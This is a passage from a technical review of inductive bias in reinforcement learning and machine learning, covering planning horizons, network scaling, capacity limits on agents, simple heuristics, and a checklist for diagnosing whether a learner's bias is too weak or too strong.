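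Arumugam and colleagues first applied this to noisy policies, which choose a random action with probability ε. Noise makes it harder to tailor a policy to the details of the model. If the true discount factor is 0.99, planning with 10% random actions has a worst-case loss of about 92, close to that of planning with γ = 0.9. In the random ten-state environments, an intermediate amount of noise gave the lowest loss, and the best amount fell as data increased. The curves of loss against noise were almost the mirror image of those for the discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that noise may shorten the effective horizon, since random actions make later states less predictable.

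A penalty that pulls the agent towards a known policy has a similar trade-off. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that pulling towards a policy that quickly visits the whole environment can speed up learning, but that a stronger pull adds more bias to the result.

Arumugam and colleagues then varied the size of the policy network in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently using three thrusters. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps each and trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to predict the craft's next state. The policy, a second network with one hidden layer of between 1 and 2,000 units, learned entirely inside this model. They averaged the results over 40 runs. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the policy grew, but in the real environment, policies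 with more than about 250 units did worse.

The agent had eight million steps of data, so scarcity may not have been the main problem. A model this small probably makes errors that more data would not remove, and a larger policy can exploit those too. The experiment covers one task and one model size, so we can't generalize from the figure of 250 units.

### What else the best horizon depends on

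*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies features of an environment that limit how much return an agent loses by planning only a short way ahead with an accurate model. One is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If the choice doesn't affect them, the agent can safely consider only the immediate reward. Another is how much the best achievable return differs between states.

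Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, built these features into a bound for learned models and asked what changes when the agent can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one distinguishable observations. They found the lowest discount factor above which the optimal policy no longer changes. Planning further ahead than that adds estimation error and no benefit. This threshold tended to fall as the observations became coarser. With one observation it was zero, because the agent has no information to tell one situation from another.

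They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the largest discount factor, 0.98, worked best. With mild sensor noise, some shorter horizons did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents acted only on their latest sensor reading. An agent with memory could average out some of the noise, so its best horizon would presumably be longer.

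The horizon should also lengthen as the agent gains experience of related tasks. In Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues' *POMRL* (2022), an agent meets a sequence of environments with similar transition probabilities. It blends the few samples from the current environment with an average over earlier ones, so its model improves from task to task. The bound on its average loss falls with both the number of tasks and the samples per task, so Khetarpal and colleagues recommend increasing the discount factor slowly. In their ten-state illustration, giving more weight to the true average environment lowered the loss and raised the best discount factor with the same amount of data.

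The same trade-off also arises when an agent knows its environment's transitions but has to infer the rewards from an expert's behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for this case with the same two parts. On four tasks, they found that a horizon shorter than the expert's often gave better results when demonstrations were scarce.

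A single horizon for the whole environment may also be too crude. In the cave example, the agent could plan far ahead about work, which it understands, and only a short way ahead about the cave. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon for each state based on the model's estimated cumulative error around that state, and this made policy learning more efficient in its tests. *AdaGamma* (2026) lets an agent learn a discount factor for each state, and notes that most deep reinforcement learning still uses a fixed one.

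### Networks that improve as they grow

Research on larger neural networks seems to support the opposite conclusion. Many deep reinforcement-learning agents have an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return from each action. Both were traditionally small, with two to five layers, because larger ones often did worse.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) changed the network architecture but not the learning algorithms. It rescales each input using its running average and spread. Each block of layers adds a correction to its input, so a signal can pass through the whole network unchanged. A final step rescales the result before the output. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three simulated humanoid tasks, a plain multilayer perceptron got worse, while SimBa kept improving.

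The SimBa paper attributes the gain to a simplicity bias, which it measured before training. It drew random weights 100 times, computed the network's output at 90,000 grid points, and split the output into slow and fast waves. The simplicity score is high when slow waves dominate, meaning the output changes gradually from point to point. SimBa scored higher than the three other architectures tested, and architectures with higher scores gained more from extra parameters. On humanoid and dog tasks, adding only the paths that skip layers raised the average return by 50 points, adding only the rescaling within layers raised it by 150, and adding all the parts together raised it by 550.

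This evidence is weaker than that of Mingard and colleagues, who changed only the spread of a network's starting weights. SimBa's rescaling steps also keep training stable, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of simplicity and stability. The score also comes from untrained networks with two inputs.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used much deeper networks with similar stabilising parts. Their agents received no demonstrations and learned to reach goals by predicting which future states follow from which actions. Increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance 2 to 5 times on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes and more than 50 times on humanoid tasks. The gains came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In one humanoid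 maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers.

The algorithm mattered as much as the size. Extra depth did not improve performance, or made it worse, with common algorithms that learn values by a different rule.

### How far the two findings agree

These results don't conflict with those from Lunar Lander because, as with double descent, the number of parameters doesn't measure how rich a policy class is. A large network with a strong preference for functions that change gradually may in effect choose from fewer policies than a smaller plain network. The Lunar Lander policies were plain networks with one hidden layer, and Arumugam and colleagues varied only the number of units.

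The source of the data also differs. The Lunar Lander policy learned inside a fixed model, so it got no new experience that could correct the errors it exploited. The agents in the later experiments kept acting in the environment they were learning about, so an agent that overestimated the return from an action would try the action and correct its estimate.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of data from the effect of network depth. One agent collected experience, and two others, one with a deep network and one with a shallow network, learned only from that experience. When the collector had a deep network and so explored widely, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector had a shallow network, both learners did about equally badly. On datasets collected in advance, there was little evidence that depth helped, and networks with 4 layers were often the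 best. A richer network therefore helped when the data covered the environment well, as we would expect from the older theory.

The two groups' results differ on whether a larger actor helps. Lee and colleagues found that enlarging the critic generally helped and enlarging the actor tended to hurt, perhaps because a good policy is simpler than its value function. This fits the Lunar Lander result. But in one of Wang and colleagues' mazes, a deeper actor helped more than a deeper critic, and the humanoid task required both to be deeper, so there is no general rule yet for the size of a policy network.

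Larger networks do not solve the problem of long horizons. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents for long simulated robot tasks on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual size. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving many cubes. Networks of up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem. Methods that shortened the horizon did much better with networks about 35 times smaller.

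Park and colleagues shortened the horizon differently from Jiang and colleagues. Many algorithms estimate a state's value from their own estimate for the next state, so errors accumulate along the chain of estimates. An algorithm can instead add up the rewards from, for example, 64 recorded steps before it relies on an estimate. This makes the chain 64 times shorter without discounting the distant goal more heavily. In a test task, the agent had to memorize the right action for every state in a row of 256 to 4,096, and any mistake sent it back to the start. An algorithm that used single steps failed at shorter row lengths than one that used 64 steps.

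Shortening the horizon can also hurt offline reinforcement learning. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an agent that learns only from fixed-length pieces of experience may be unable to tell the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. This is an approximation error, like the horizon term in the bound.

Training on distant goals can also harm an agent's short-range skills. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained policies to imitate recorded behaviour, using states reached later in the recordings as goals. All the policies then took the same test, in which a perfect planner gave them a series of nearby goals. Those trained on more distant goals did much worse. A distant goal gives little information about the next action. A robot that has to move three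 objects, for example, can reach the same final arrangement by moving them in up to six different orders. Policies that also learned from estimated values suffered less.

But a failure at long range doesn't prove that the horizon is too long. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner that used a learned model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. With the same model and task, changing the planner's objective to a learned estimate of how long each goal would take to reach raised success to 98% at both distances. With another model, whose predictions drifted further from reality, the new objective reached 34%, compared with 70% for a simpler objective, because the learned estimate was unreliable on the states that this model predicted.

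## How limited memory and limited time change the best agent

A designer can shorten an agent's planning horizon when data are scarce and lengthen it later. Limits on memory and time are harder to remove. An agent can store only so much information about the state of its environment, and it has only so many steps in which to learn something and then use it. The best policy under these limits can differ greatly from the best policy without them.

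### The bits a task requires

*Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks on a row of cells. In one task, both rewards lie to the agent's right, so a policy that always moves right collects both. In the other, a reward lies on each side, and the agent has to turn around after collecting one of them. Its action then depends on which reward remains, which takes one bit to store. An agent that cannot store that bit has to pick one direction, so it can collect only one reward.

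Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compression, extends this reasoning to any task and any capacity. When a program compresses a photograph by discarding detail, the rate is the number of bits it keeps and the distortion is the average error in the result. The theory gives the lowest possible distortion at each rate.

In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent compresses its own state. An encoding turns each real state S into an internal state S̃, sometimes at random, and the agent chooses its action from S̃ alone. The rate is the mutual information I(S; S̃), the average number of bits that the internal state reveals about the real one. The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal policy π* in the real state and the agent's policy π in the internal one. For an agent with a capacity of R bits, the lowest possible distortion is

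D(R) = min E[D_KL(π*(· | S) ‖ π(· | S̃))], over all encodings with I(S; S̃) ≤ R.

The complexity of the environment is the smallest R for which D(R) is zero, which is the fewest bits about the state that an agent needs to behave optimally. A vast environment can have low complexity. For example, if moving right is always optimal, the complexity is zero however long the row is.

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a column of three cells, and a goal is equally likely to be above or below it. The agent needs one bit of information about the goal to behave optimally. With half a bit, one of the best encodings reveals the goal's side on half of the trials and nothing on the others. The agent's distortion is zero when it knows the side and one bit when it doesn't, because it then moves up or down with equal probability. The average distortion is half a bit, and in general D(R) = 1 − R for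 this task. If the goal is above on 70% of trials, optimal behaviour requires only 0.88 bits, because the agent can partly predict the goal's side.

### How much return the missing bits can cost

Turner and colleagues prove that the return of the best limited agent, in their sense of best, falls short of the optimum by at most

√D(R) / (√2 (1 − γ)²),

where γ is the discount factor, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and D(R) is in natural-logarithm units, in which a bit is about 0.69. The proof has three steps:

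1. Suppose that, in the states the optimal policy visits, the two policies' choices differ by a probability of ε on average. Different choices lead to different states, and the differences build up over the horizon. The two policies' visits to pairs of states and actions therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. A policy's return is its average reward over those pairs, times 1/(1 − γ). The two returns therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − γ)².
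3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the difference in choices in any state to the square root of half the divergence there. Averaging over states gives ε ≤ √(D(R)/2).

The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, and in the three-cell column the bound falls below 10 only when the agent has at least 0.97 of the one bit it needs. Turner and colleagues offer a variant for small capacities, but with γ = 0.9 it can reach 100. The theorem therefore guarantees smaller losses for better encodings, but it does not predict the size of the loss in a short task.

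The measure also counts only what an agent must know about its state when it acts. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions in each of 1,000 states, and the right choices follow no pattern. It never needs more than one bit at a time to act correctly, but it has to learn the whole list of right actions, which takes about 1,000 bits to write down. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes a measure that would capture that difficulty. It estimates the length of the shortest program for each policy and rates an environment as easy if many simple policies earn high rewards. By either measure, a complicated environment can be easy to act in.

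### Specialising and hedging

To find out how limited agents behave, Turner and colleagues computed the best encodings for a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the centre, and a goal worth 1 appears in one of two other cells. The state consists of the agent's position and an indicator of which cell holds the goal. The researchers varied the positions of the two cells and placed the goal in them with either equal probabilities or probabilities of 70% and 30%.

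Goals on opposite edges take about one bit, because each is a single step from the centre. Opposite corners are the most complex pair, because each takes two steps to reach and no step towards one is also a step towards the other.

An agent with too little capacity specialised only when one goal was easier to exploit. When one goal was in a corner and the other on the adjacent edge, it favoured the edge goal, which was closer, especially if that goal was also more likely. When the goals were on two edges and equally likely, it headed for each with probability one half. When they were in opposite corners, its path was close to a random walk.

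Hedging makes sense if the agent can keep trying. Suppose the agent in the three-cell column knows nothing about its state, and each trial lasts until it reaches the goal. If it always moves up, it earns 1 on half of the trials and nothing on the rest. If it flips a coin at every step, it always reaches the goal eventually, and its average return is 0.79 with γ = 0.9.

But Turner and colleagues' agent imitates the optimal policy as closely as its capacity allows, which is not the same as maximising reward. If the goal is above on 70% of trials and the agent has only one move, the closest imitation is to move up 70% of the time. That succeeds on 58% of trials, whereas always moving up would succeed on 70%. The hedging in their results therefore comes partly from how they define distortion.

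A test that weights every case equally can make a specialist look worse than it is. *Made to Measure* (Bullock and Todd, 1999) describes two hypothetical professors who advise students on job offers from pairs of universities. One is right on 80% of all possible pairs and the other on 70%. Students may still do better with the second professor if the first is wrong on the pairs that come up most often or matter most.

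### Why performance can collapse

A limited agent's distortion always rises as its capacity falls, but the rise can be slow at first and then sudden. In the task with goals on opposite edges, one bit is enough to separate the states that call for moving up from those that call for moving down. With less than a bit, every grouping mixes states that need opposite actions, and performance drops sharply. Turner and colleagues use the slope of D(R) to measure how badly two goals conflict.

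The complexity of a pair of goals does not by itself predict how well an agent with little capacity will do. Two adjacent corners are a more complex pair than two opposite edges, but agents with very little capacity did better on the corners. If both goals are in the top row, moving up brings an agent closer to either one, even if it cannot tell them apart.

Turner and colleagues present this as a better explanation of specialised animals than the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all tasks are equally likely. They point to mosquitoes, some of which feed mainly on humans, while an African generalist feeds on cows, birds and lizards. Their model fits the idea that a small-brained animal should specialise when one kind of prey yields much more for the effort than the others. The mosquitoes only illustrate this idea, since the model is limited to grids of nine cells and does not include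 how an animal would learn its policy.

### A simple agent in an environment it cannot represent

Turner and colleagues' encodings require someone to know the optimal policy already. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) study an agent that has to learn in an environment far too complex for it to store, such as the web seen through a screen and operated with a keyboard. The agent gets one endless stream of observations and never starts over.

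The agent keeps a summary of its situation and updates the summary by a fixed rule after each observation. For each pair of summary and action, it stores an estimate of the return, with a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried. It also lengthens its planning horizon as it gains experience.

Dong and colleagues define distortion differently from Turner and colleagues. They compare the best returns the agent could get after two histories that lead to the same summary, if it took the same next action after each. The distortion is the largest difference between these returns across all summaries, actions and sufficiently long horizons. If it is zero, the summary omits nothing that matters for predicting returns.

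They prove that the agent's long-run average reward ends up within four times the distortion of the best that any policy could achieve. In some environments, every policy that relies on the summary falls short by at least the distortion, so the bound could be tightened by at most a factor of four. The learning time depends on the number of summaries and actions, and on how long it takes to measure the average reward of the best policy that uses the summary, but not on the size of the environment.

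Their example is a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs 50 cents a step, while slow service is free and has a one-half chance of finishing at each step. New customers rarely arrive if any of the last dozen had to wait longer than one step. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present.

Always serving fast earns 50 cents a step, compared with about 9 cents for always serving slowly. A single fast service does not pay, because the station's reputation recovers only after twelve consecutive fast services. Two simple comparison agents therefore never left the slow mode. One estimated the arrival rate and assumed it was fixed, and the other could test the effect of a small amount of fast service. Dong and colleagues' agent eventually learned that its own choices affected future arrivals, although its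 summary did not include reputation.

The guarantee is very weak, as they acknowledge. With two summaries, two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken more than 10¹⁶ steps. In the simulation, the agent needed a smoother schedule than the one in the proof to learn in a reasonable time. The designer also has to supply the rule for updating the summary, and this rule is the agent's main inductive bias. The theorem shows how much reward a poor rule can lose the agent, but not how to find a good one.

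### Habits and reaction time

Keeping less information about the state may also make decisions faster. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, measure a policy's complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, which is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state. They penalize their simulated agent for departing from its habits. When it takes action a in state s, its reward falls by β(log π(a | s) − log p(a)), where p(a) is how often it has recently taken that action across all states and β is the strength of the penalty.

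They use the average of the same log ratio in each state to predict how long a decision takes:

RT(s) = RT₀ + m · D_KL(π(· | s) ‖ p),

where RT₀ is the time for the movement itself and m is a scale. Suppose an agent moves right 70% of the time overall and up 10% of the time. A state in which it always moves right adds 0.36m to its reaction time, and one in which it always moves up adds 2.30m. The formula extends a finding by W. E. Hick in 1952 that people's response times grow roughly in proportion to the information in a choice.

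Wu and Sims trained agents on a frozen lake with holes and on a grid with a cliff along one side. More complex policies got more reward on both. As β increased, the predicted reaction time fell to the baseline in much of each grid, but it remained longer near the holes and on the narrow path above the cliff, where a mistake loses a lot of reward.

They then moved each agent through 20 variants of its grid, with 100 episodes in each. Agents with a large penalty lost less reward at each change than agents with a small one, which Wu and Sims interpret as robustness. But the return that agents reached by the end of each variant fell steadily as the penalty grew. An agent that has learned little can lose only a little reward when the grid changes, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that the penalty helped.

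The reaction times are also only predictions. Wu and Sims chose RT₀ and m arbitrarily and did not fit the model to human data.

### When learning is not worth the time

An agent with plenty of memory may still lack the time to use it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) ask when an agent should learn about its environment and when it should follow a fixed rule. Their simplest task is a two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses between two slot machines over a lifetime of T pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a random amount around a mean μ, which is drawn once per lifetime from a bell curve centred on −1.

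The width of that curve, σ_p, measures how uncertain it is which arm is better. The width of the noise on each pull, σ_l, measures how slowly the agent can find out. If the agent first tries the noisy arm n times and then sticks with whichever arm looks better, the best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = argmax { −n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)] }, over all n.

The −n is there because each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. After those pulls, the agent has an estimate μ̂ of the mean, and uses the noisy arm for the other T − n pulls if μ̂ is above zero. The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, −1, and the average payout so far, r̄:

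μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²).

With σ_p = 1, the noisy arm is the better one in 16% of lifetimes. The formula then gives these values of n*:

| Noise on each pull (σ_l) | Lifetime of 100 pulls | Lifetime of 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 14 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 22 |

For the shorter lifetime, the best number of exploratory pulls rises from 2 to 3 as the noise grows, then drops straight to 0, because one or two very noisy pulls almost never change the agent's choice. With σ_l = 3, a single exploratory pull gives up 1 unit of reward and adds less than 0.01 over the next 99 pulls. Exploration is worthwhile only if the agent does enough of it, and a short lifetime may leave too few pulls to make up for the lost reward. With 1,000 pulls, the best number drops to 0 at a noise width of about 5.

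There are therefore two reasons not to learn. The noisy arm may be so unlikely to be better that exploring it is a waste, or finding out which arm is better may matter but take too long. With σ_l = 1.6 and 100 pulls, the agent that never explores pulls the worse arm in 16% of its lifetimes but still earns more on average than any agent that explores for a fixed number of pulls. An agent that could stop exploring after a few bad payouts would lose less, so its boundary would lie at a higher level of noise.

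Lange and Sprekeler then asked whether neural networks would learn the same strategies. They trained LSTM networks on many lifetimes of the bandit. The weights were fixed within a lifetime, so a network could adapt only through its memory of past actions and payouts. To count exploratory pulls, they tested the networks on bandits in which the noisy arm was always the worse one. The networks explored where the formula recommends it and chose the safe arm where it doesn't, and the boundary between the two behaviors moved with lifetime as predicted.

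Close to the boundary, exploring and not exploring yield almost the same reward, so the return has two separate peaks. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks near the boundary, varying only their starting conditions. Exploring was slightly better in theory, but some networks never tried the noisy arm, while the others explored and learned. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. A single training run near such a boundary can therefore be misleading about which bias suits the task.

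### Safe rewards and distant ones

The researchers repeated the test in a six-by-six grid with three invisible goals. The goal with a small reward was always in the same place. The one with a medium reward was in one of five places and the one with a large reward in one of eleven, and both moved between lifetimes. After reaching a goal, the agent returned to its starting corner and could set out again.

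Networks trained for short lifetimes walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained for longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those trained for the longest searched for the large one and then took a shorter path to it. When too little of the lifetime remained to reach the distant goal, they switched to the small reward.

These strategies transferred poorly, and networks earned less reward per step the more their test lifetime differed from their training lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this matters for robots trained in simulation. Engineers may want such a robot to adapt quickly to the real world, to avoid damage, but training it for a short adaptation period favours a robot that explores too little to find the best policy.

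### Simple rules in suitable environments

Psychologists had argued long before this that simple rules can be the best choice in the right environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, call a rule of thumb ecologically rational to the extent that it suits the environment where someone uses it. They built on the work of Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

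Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two options scores higher on something, such as which of two houses costs more. It checks the cues in order of reliability and follows the first one that distinguishes the options. Another rule, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option.

Which rule works best depends on the environment. Suppose three cues contribute 4, 2 and 1 points to the true score of the house they favour. Take-the-best then always agrees with the full sum, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss call cues whose reliability declines this steeply noncompensatory. If each cue contributes one point, tallying is always right, and take-the-best fails whenever the other two cues both disagree with the first. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) adds that take-the-best suits environments where cues overlap and learners have few examples.

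*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) compared take-the-best with ordinary linear regression in an experiment on house prices. Regression estimates a weight for every cue and accounts for overlaps between cues. Take-the-best predicted new cases better when data were scarce, with only 20 training cases, but regression predicted better with 100.

More elaborate learners can also have a larger advantage in richer environments. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) trained neural networks on tasks that each combined one of three stimulus features with one of three response fingers, then tested them on combinations they had never practised. After training on three of the nine tasks, networks with and without an attention mechanism both reached about 25% accuracy. After training on six, the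 plain network reached 49% and the networks with attention reached between 66% and 95%.

Parpart and colleagues use their results to criticise the idea that ignoring information is itself an advantage. They start from a regression with a bell-curve prior centred on zero for each weight, and assume that the learner knows which option each cue favours. Narrowing the prior shrinks all the weights towards zero, but also makes them more equal. The choice between two options depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, so in the limit every cue counts equally, which is tallying. Tallying is therefore Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior, and no amount of data can change its weights. A second model, with a prior that suppresses the overlaps between cues, becomes take-the-best as its prior is strengthened.

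Parpart and colleagues tested priors of every strength on 20 datasets previously used to compare such rules with regression. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20, whatever the number of training cases. They conclude that simple rules succeed because the rules approximate a suitable prior, and that a softer version of the same prior does better. *Robust priors for regularized regression* later applied this by shrinking the regression weights towards a simple rule's answer instead of towards zero, as is usual.

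The advice to weaken a bias as data accumulate applies to restrictions, but according to Parpart and colleagues, a preference that matches the environment has the right strength at every sample size.

Parpart and colleagues' argument does not apply directly to the bandit. Their learner already has the data and can process them without any limit on computation, so throwing any away can only hurt. The bandit agent has to use a pull to get each piece of information, and it does better to go without when that pull would give up too much reward. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people face a similar limit. The brain may use simple rules because better ones take too much computation, or it may use something close to the intermediate models, whose choices merely resemble those of a simple rule.

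## How to tell whether a bias is too weak, too strong or of the wrong kind

Different biases can produce the same behaviour in a trained program, as they can in people, and a poor score has many possible causes besides a poor bias. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least time and compute, since they rule out explanations that would make the results of more demanding tests hard to interpret.

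| Sign | Likely diagnosis | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Training error is higher than in a smaller class that the learner's class contains | Training failed | Change the optimiser or its settings |
| Training error stays well above the noise in the data | Too strong | Loosen the bias and see whether training error falls |
| Training error is low but test error is high | Too weak, or the wrong kind | Plot learning curves against a stronger bias |
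| The stronger bias wins with few examples and loses with many | Too strong at the larger size | Vary the strength at the size that matters |
| Error is lowest at an intermediate strength | Strength about right | Compare with a bias of another kind |
| No strength comes close to a rival of another kind | Wrong kind | Remove a structure from the data |
| Two learners have the same test error | Their biases may still differ | Test cases on which their rules disagree |

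### 1. Rule out bad training and unequal tuning

If one hypothesis class contains another, the best function in the larger class fits the training data at least as well as the best in the smaller one. So if the larger class ends up with a higher training error, training has failed to find that function. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues saw this in image classifiers. A plain network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20, although the 36 extra layers could have passed their input on unchanged. The cause was a failure of training rather than too weak a bias, and adding paths that let signals skip layers fixed it.

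It is also easy to tune one learner more carefully than its rival. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) took care to avoid this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* They compared ensembles of decision trees with neural networks on 45 tables of data, such as house sales and credit records, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. They tried about 400 random settings of each method on each table. For every number of tries, they recorded the test score of the setting that did best on validation data, and they repeated this with the tries in 15 different orders. Trees led at every number of tries.

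Even a carefully measured curve holds only for the kind of search that produced it. In *TabArena* (2025), a later benchmark, neural networks caught up with tree-based models when they were given more time and their predictions were combined across several hyperparameter settings.

Changing one training setting can reverse a comparison between two biases. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. One version predicted each coordinate as a number, and the other divided each axis into bins and predicted the right bin. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, had found that bins worked better on a similar task. Liu and colleagues found the same on large datasets when they trained the number version in the simplest way. Its small errors accumulated as it predicted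 many steps from its own output, sometimes until the predicted planet fell into the sun. They then added random noise to the positions it saw in training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. With the best noise level, the number version was more accurate than the bin version at every data size.

### 2. Compare training error with test error

If training works but training error stays well above the noise in the data, the bias excludes or heavily penalises the true answer. A designer can estimate the noise by measuring the same input several times or checking how often experts disagree about it.

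A low training error with a high test error means that too many wrong hypotheses fit the data. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves whose values they had divided into 128 or 7,000 bins. With 10,000 training values, the networks overfitted severely. With a million, the gap between training and test error was negligible for 128 bins but still noticeable for 7,000. Finer bins give a weaker bias because the network has to learn that neighbouring bins are close together.

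A large gap between training and test error doesn't show whether a bias is too weak or of the wrong kind. A learner that sorts blocks only by colour, when the task depends on something else, can fit its two training examples perfectly and then fail on new blocks, just as a learner with too weak a bias can.

The test set also has to match how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same card payment records. Alice investigates past fraud, so she can hold out a random sample of payments. Bob wants to stop new fraud, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. A random split would overstate the accuracy of models that exploit patterns tied to a particular period, so Bob might keep a bias that fails on new fraud.

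### 3. Plot learning curves for a stronger and a weaker bias

A learning curve shows test error against the number of training examples. Comparing two learners' curves can show a designer when a bias is too strong, which a single test score can't. Suppose the error of a learner with a strong bias is 8 + 200/n per cent after n examples, and that of a learner with a weaker bias is 2 + 800/n (invented formulas). With 50 examples, the errors are 12% and 18%. At 100 examples the curves cross at 10%. With 1,000, the errors are 8.2% and 2.8%, and the first curve has nearly flattened out. With more than 100 examples, the stronger bias is too strong, and the level at which its curve flattens is a rough estimate of its approximation error plus the noise.

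Increasing the training data from a million to 100 million values brought little further gain with 128 bins, but results with 7,000 bins kept improving.

A crossing can still be misleading. *RoFE* (Qiao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified images with few labels. A pretrained network turned each image into several hundred numbers, which were given to two learners. One was a linear classifier, which has a strong bias. The other was a tabular foundation model, a transformer that is trained in advance on many tables and then predicts new rows of an unfamiliar table from that table's labelled rows, without changing its weights. Because such models expect fewer columns, the numbers were first compressed with principal component analysis. The scores below are averages over 24 tasks. For two classes, the score is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative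 one.

| Labelled images per class | Linear classifier | Foundation model | Foundation model, columns rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| 50 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 77.9 |
| 100 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| 250 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| All available | 81.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

The foundation model overtakes the linear classifier at about 100 images per class. Qiao and colleagues traced its poor start to the way it prepares its input, so that start need not mean its bias is too weak for small datasets. The compressed columns differ in spread, and those with little spread hold mostly noise. The model rescales every column to the same spread, which magnifies that noise. If the compression keeps as many columns as it can, all labelled images end up equally far apart, whatever they show, with a distance of exactly 10 between every pair when there are 50 images.

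Mixing the columns with a random rotation before the rescaling preserves most of the distances. With this change, the foundation model matched the linear classifier at 10 images per class and beat it at every larger size. A designer could therefore fix the model's apparent weakness without strengthening its bias.

### 4. Vary the strength along a nested family

A designer can compare two biases by their learning curves. To find the right strength, the designer should train with every class in a series, each containing the one before, at the data size that matters. The complexity-capped learner had its lowest error when the cap equalled the target's complexity, and in small environments the best planning horizon was between the shortest and the longest.

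The sizes of bins form such a family if each step splits every bin in two. Liu and colleagues found the most accurate predictions of planetary orbits at an intermediate number of bins, and the best number rose with the amount of data. Too few bins blur the position, and too many leave the network without enough examples of each. On the sine waves, they measured how well the network's internal representation of the bins matched their true order along the axis. The unexplained share of the variation was about

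0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

If the best bias lies between the weakest and strongest in a family, and moves towards the weaker end as data accumulate, that is good evidence that the family controls the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. An optimum at the weak end suggests that the whole family is too strong, and one at the strong end suggests extending the family to stronger biases. If the error hardly changes along the family, the family probably controls something that doesn't matter for the task. The designer should choose the strength on validation data and keep the test data for the final measurement, because the lowest of many test errors is partly due to luck.

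An interior optimum shows only the best strength for one kind of bias, and that kind may still be wrong for the task.

### 5. Change the data

If a learner succeeds because it exploits some structure in the data, removing that structure should remove its advantage, while learners that ignore the structure should do as well as before.

To find out why decision trees beat neural networks on tabular data, Grinsztajn and colleagues treated each row of a table as a point in a space with one axis per column, then rotated the points at random. Each new column was a mixture of the original ones, such as age and weight. The rotation destroys no information, because anyone who knows it can undo it. But a decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it relies on the columns having separate meanings. Rotation should not affect simple networks, because their training treats all rotated versions of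 a task alike, as Li and colleagues showed for fully connected networks.

After the rotation, the networks were ahead of the trees. A type of network called a ResNet kept its accuracy, while every other method lost some. The trees' advantage had therefore depended on the original columns. Two further experiments fitted this explanation:

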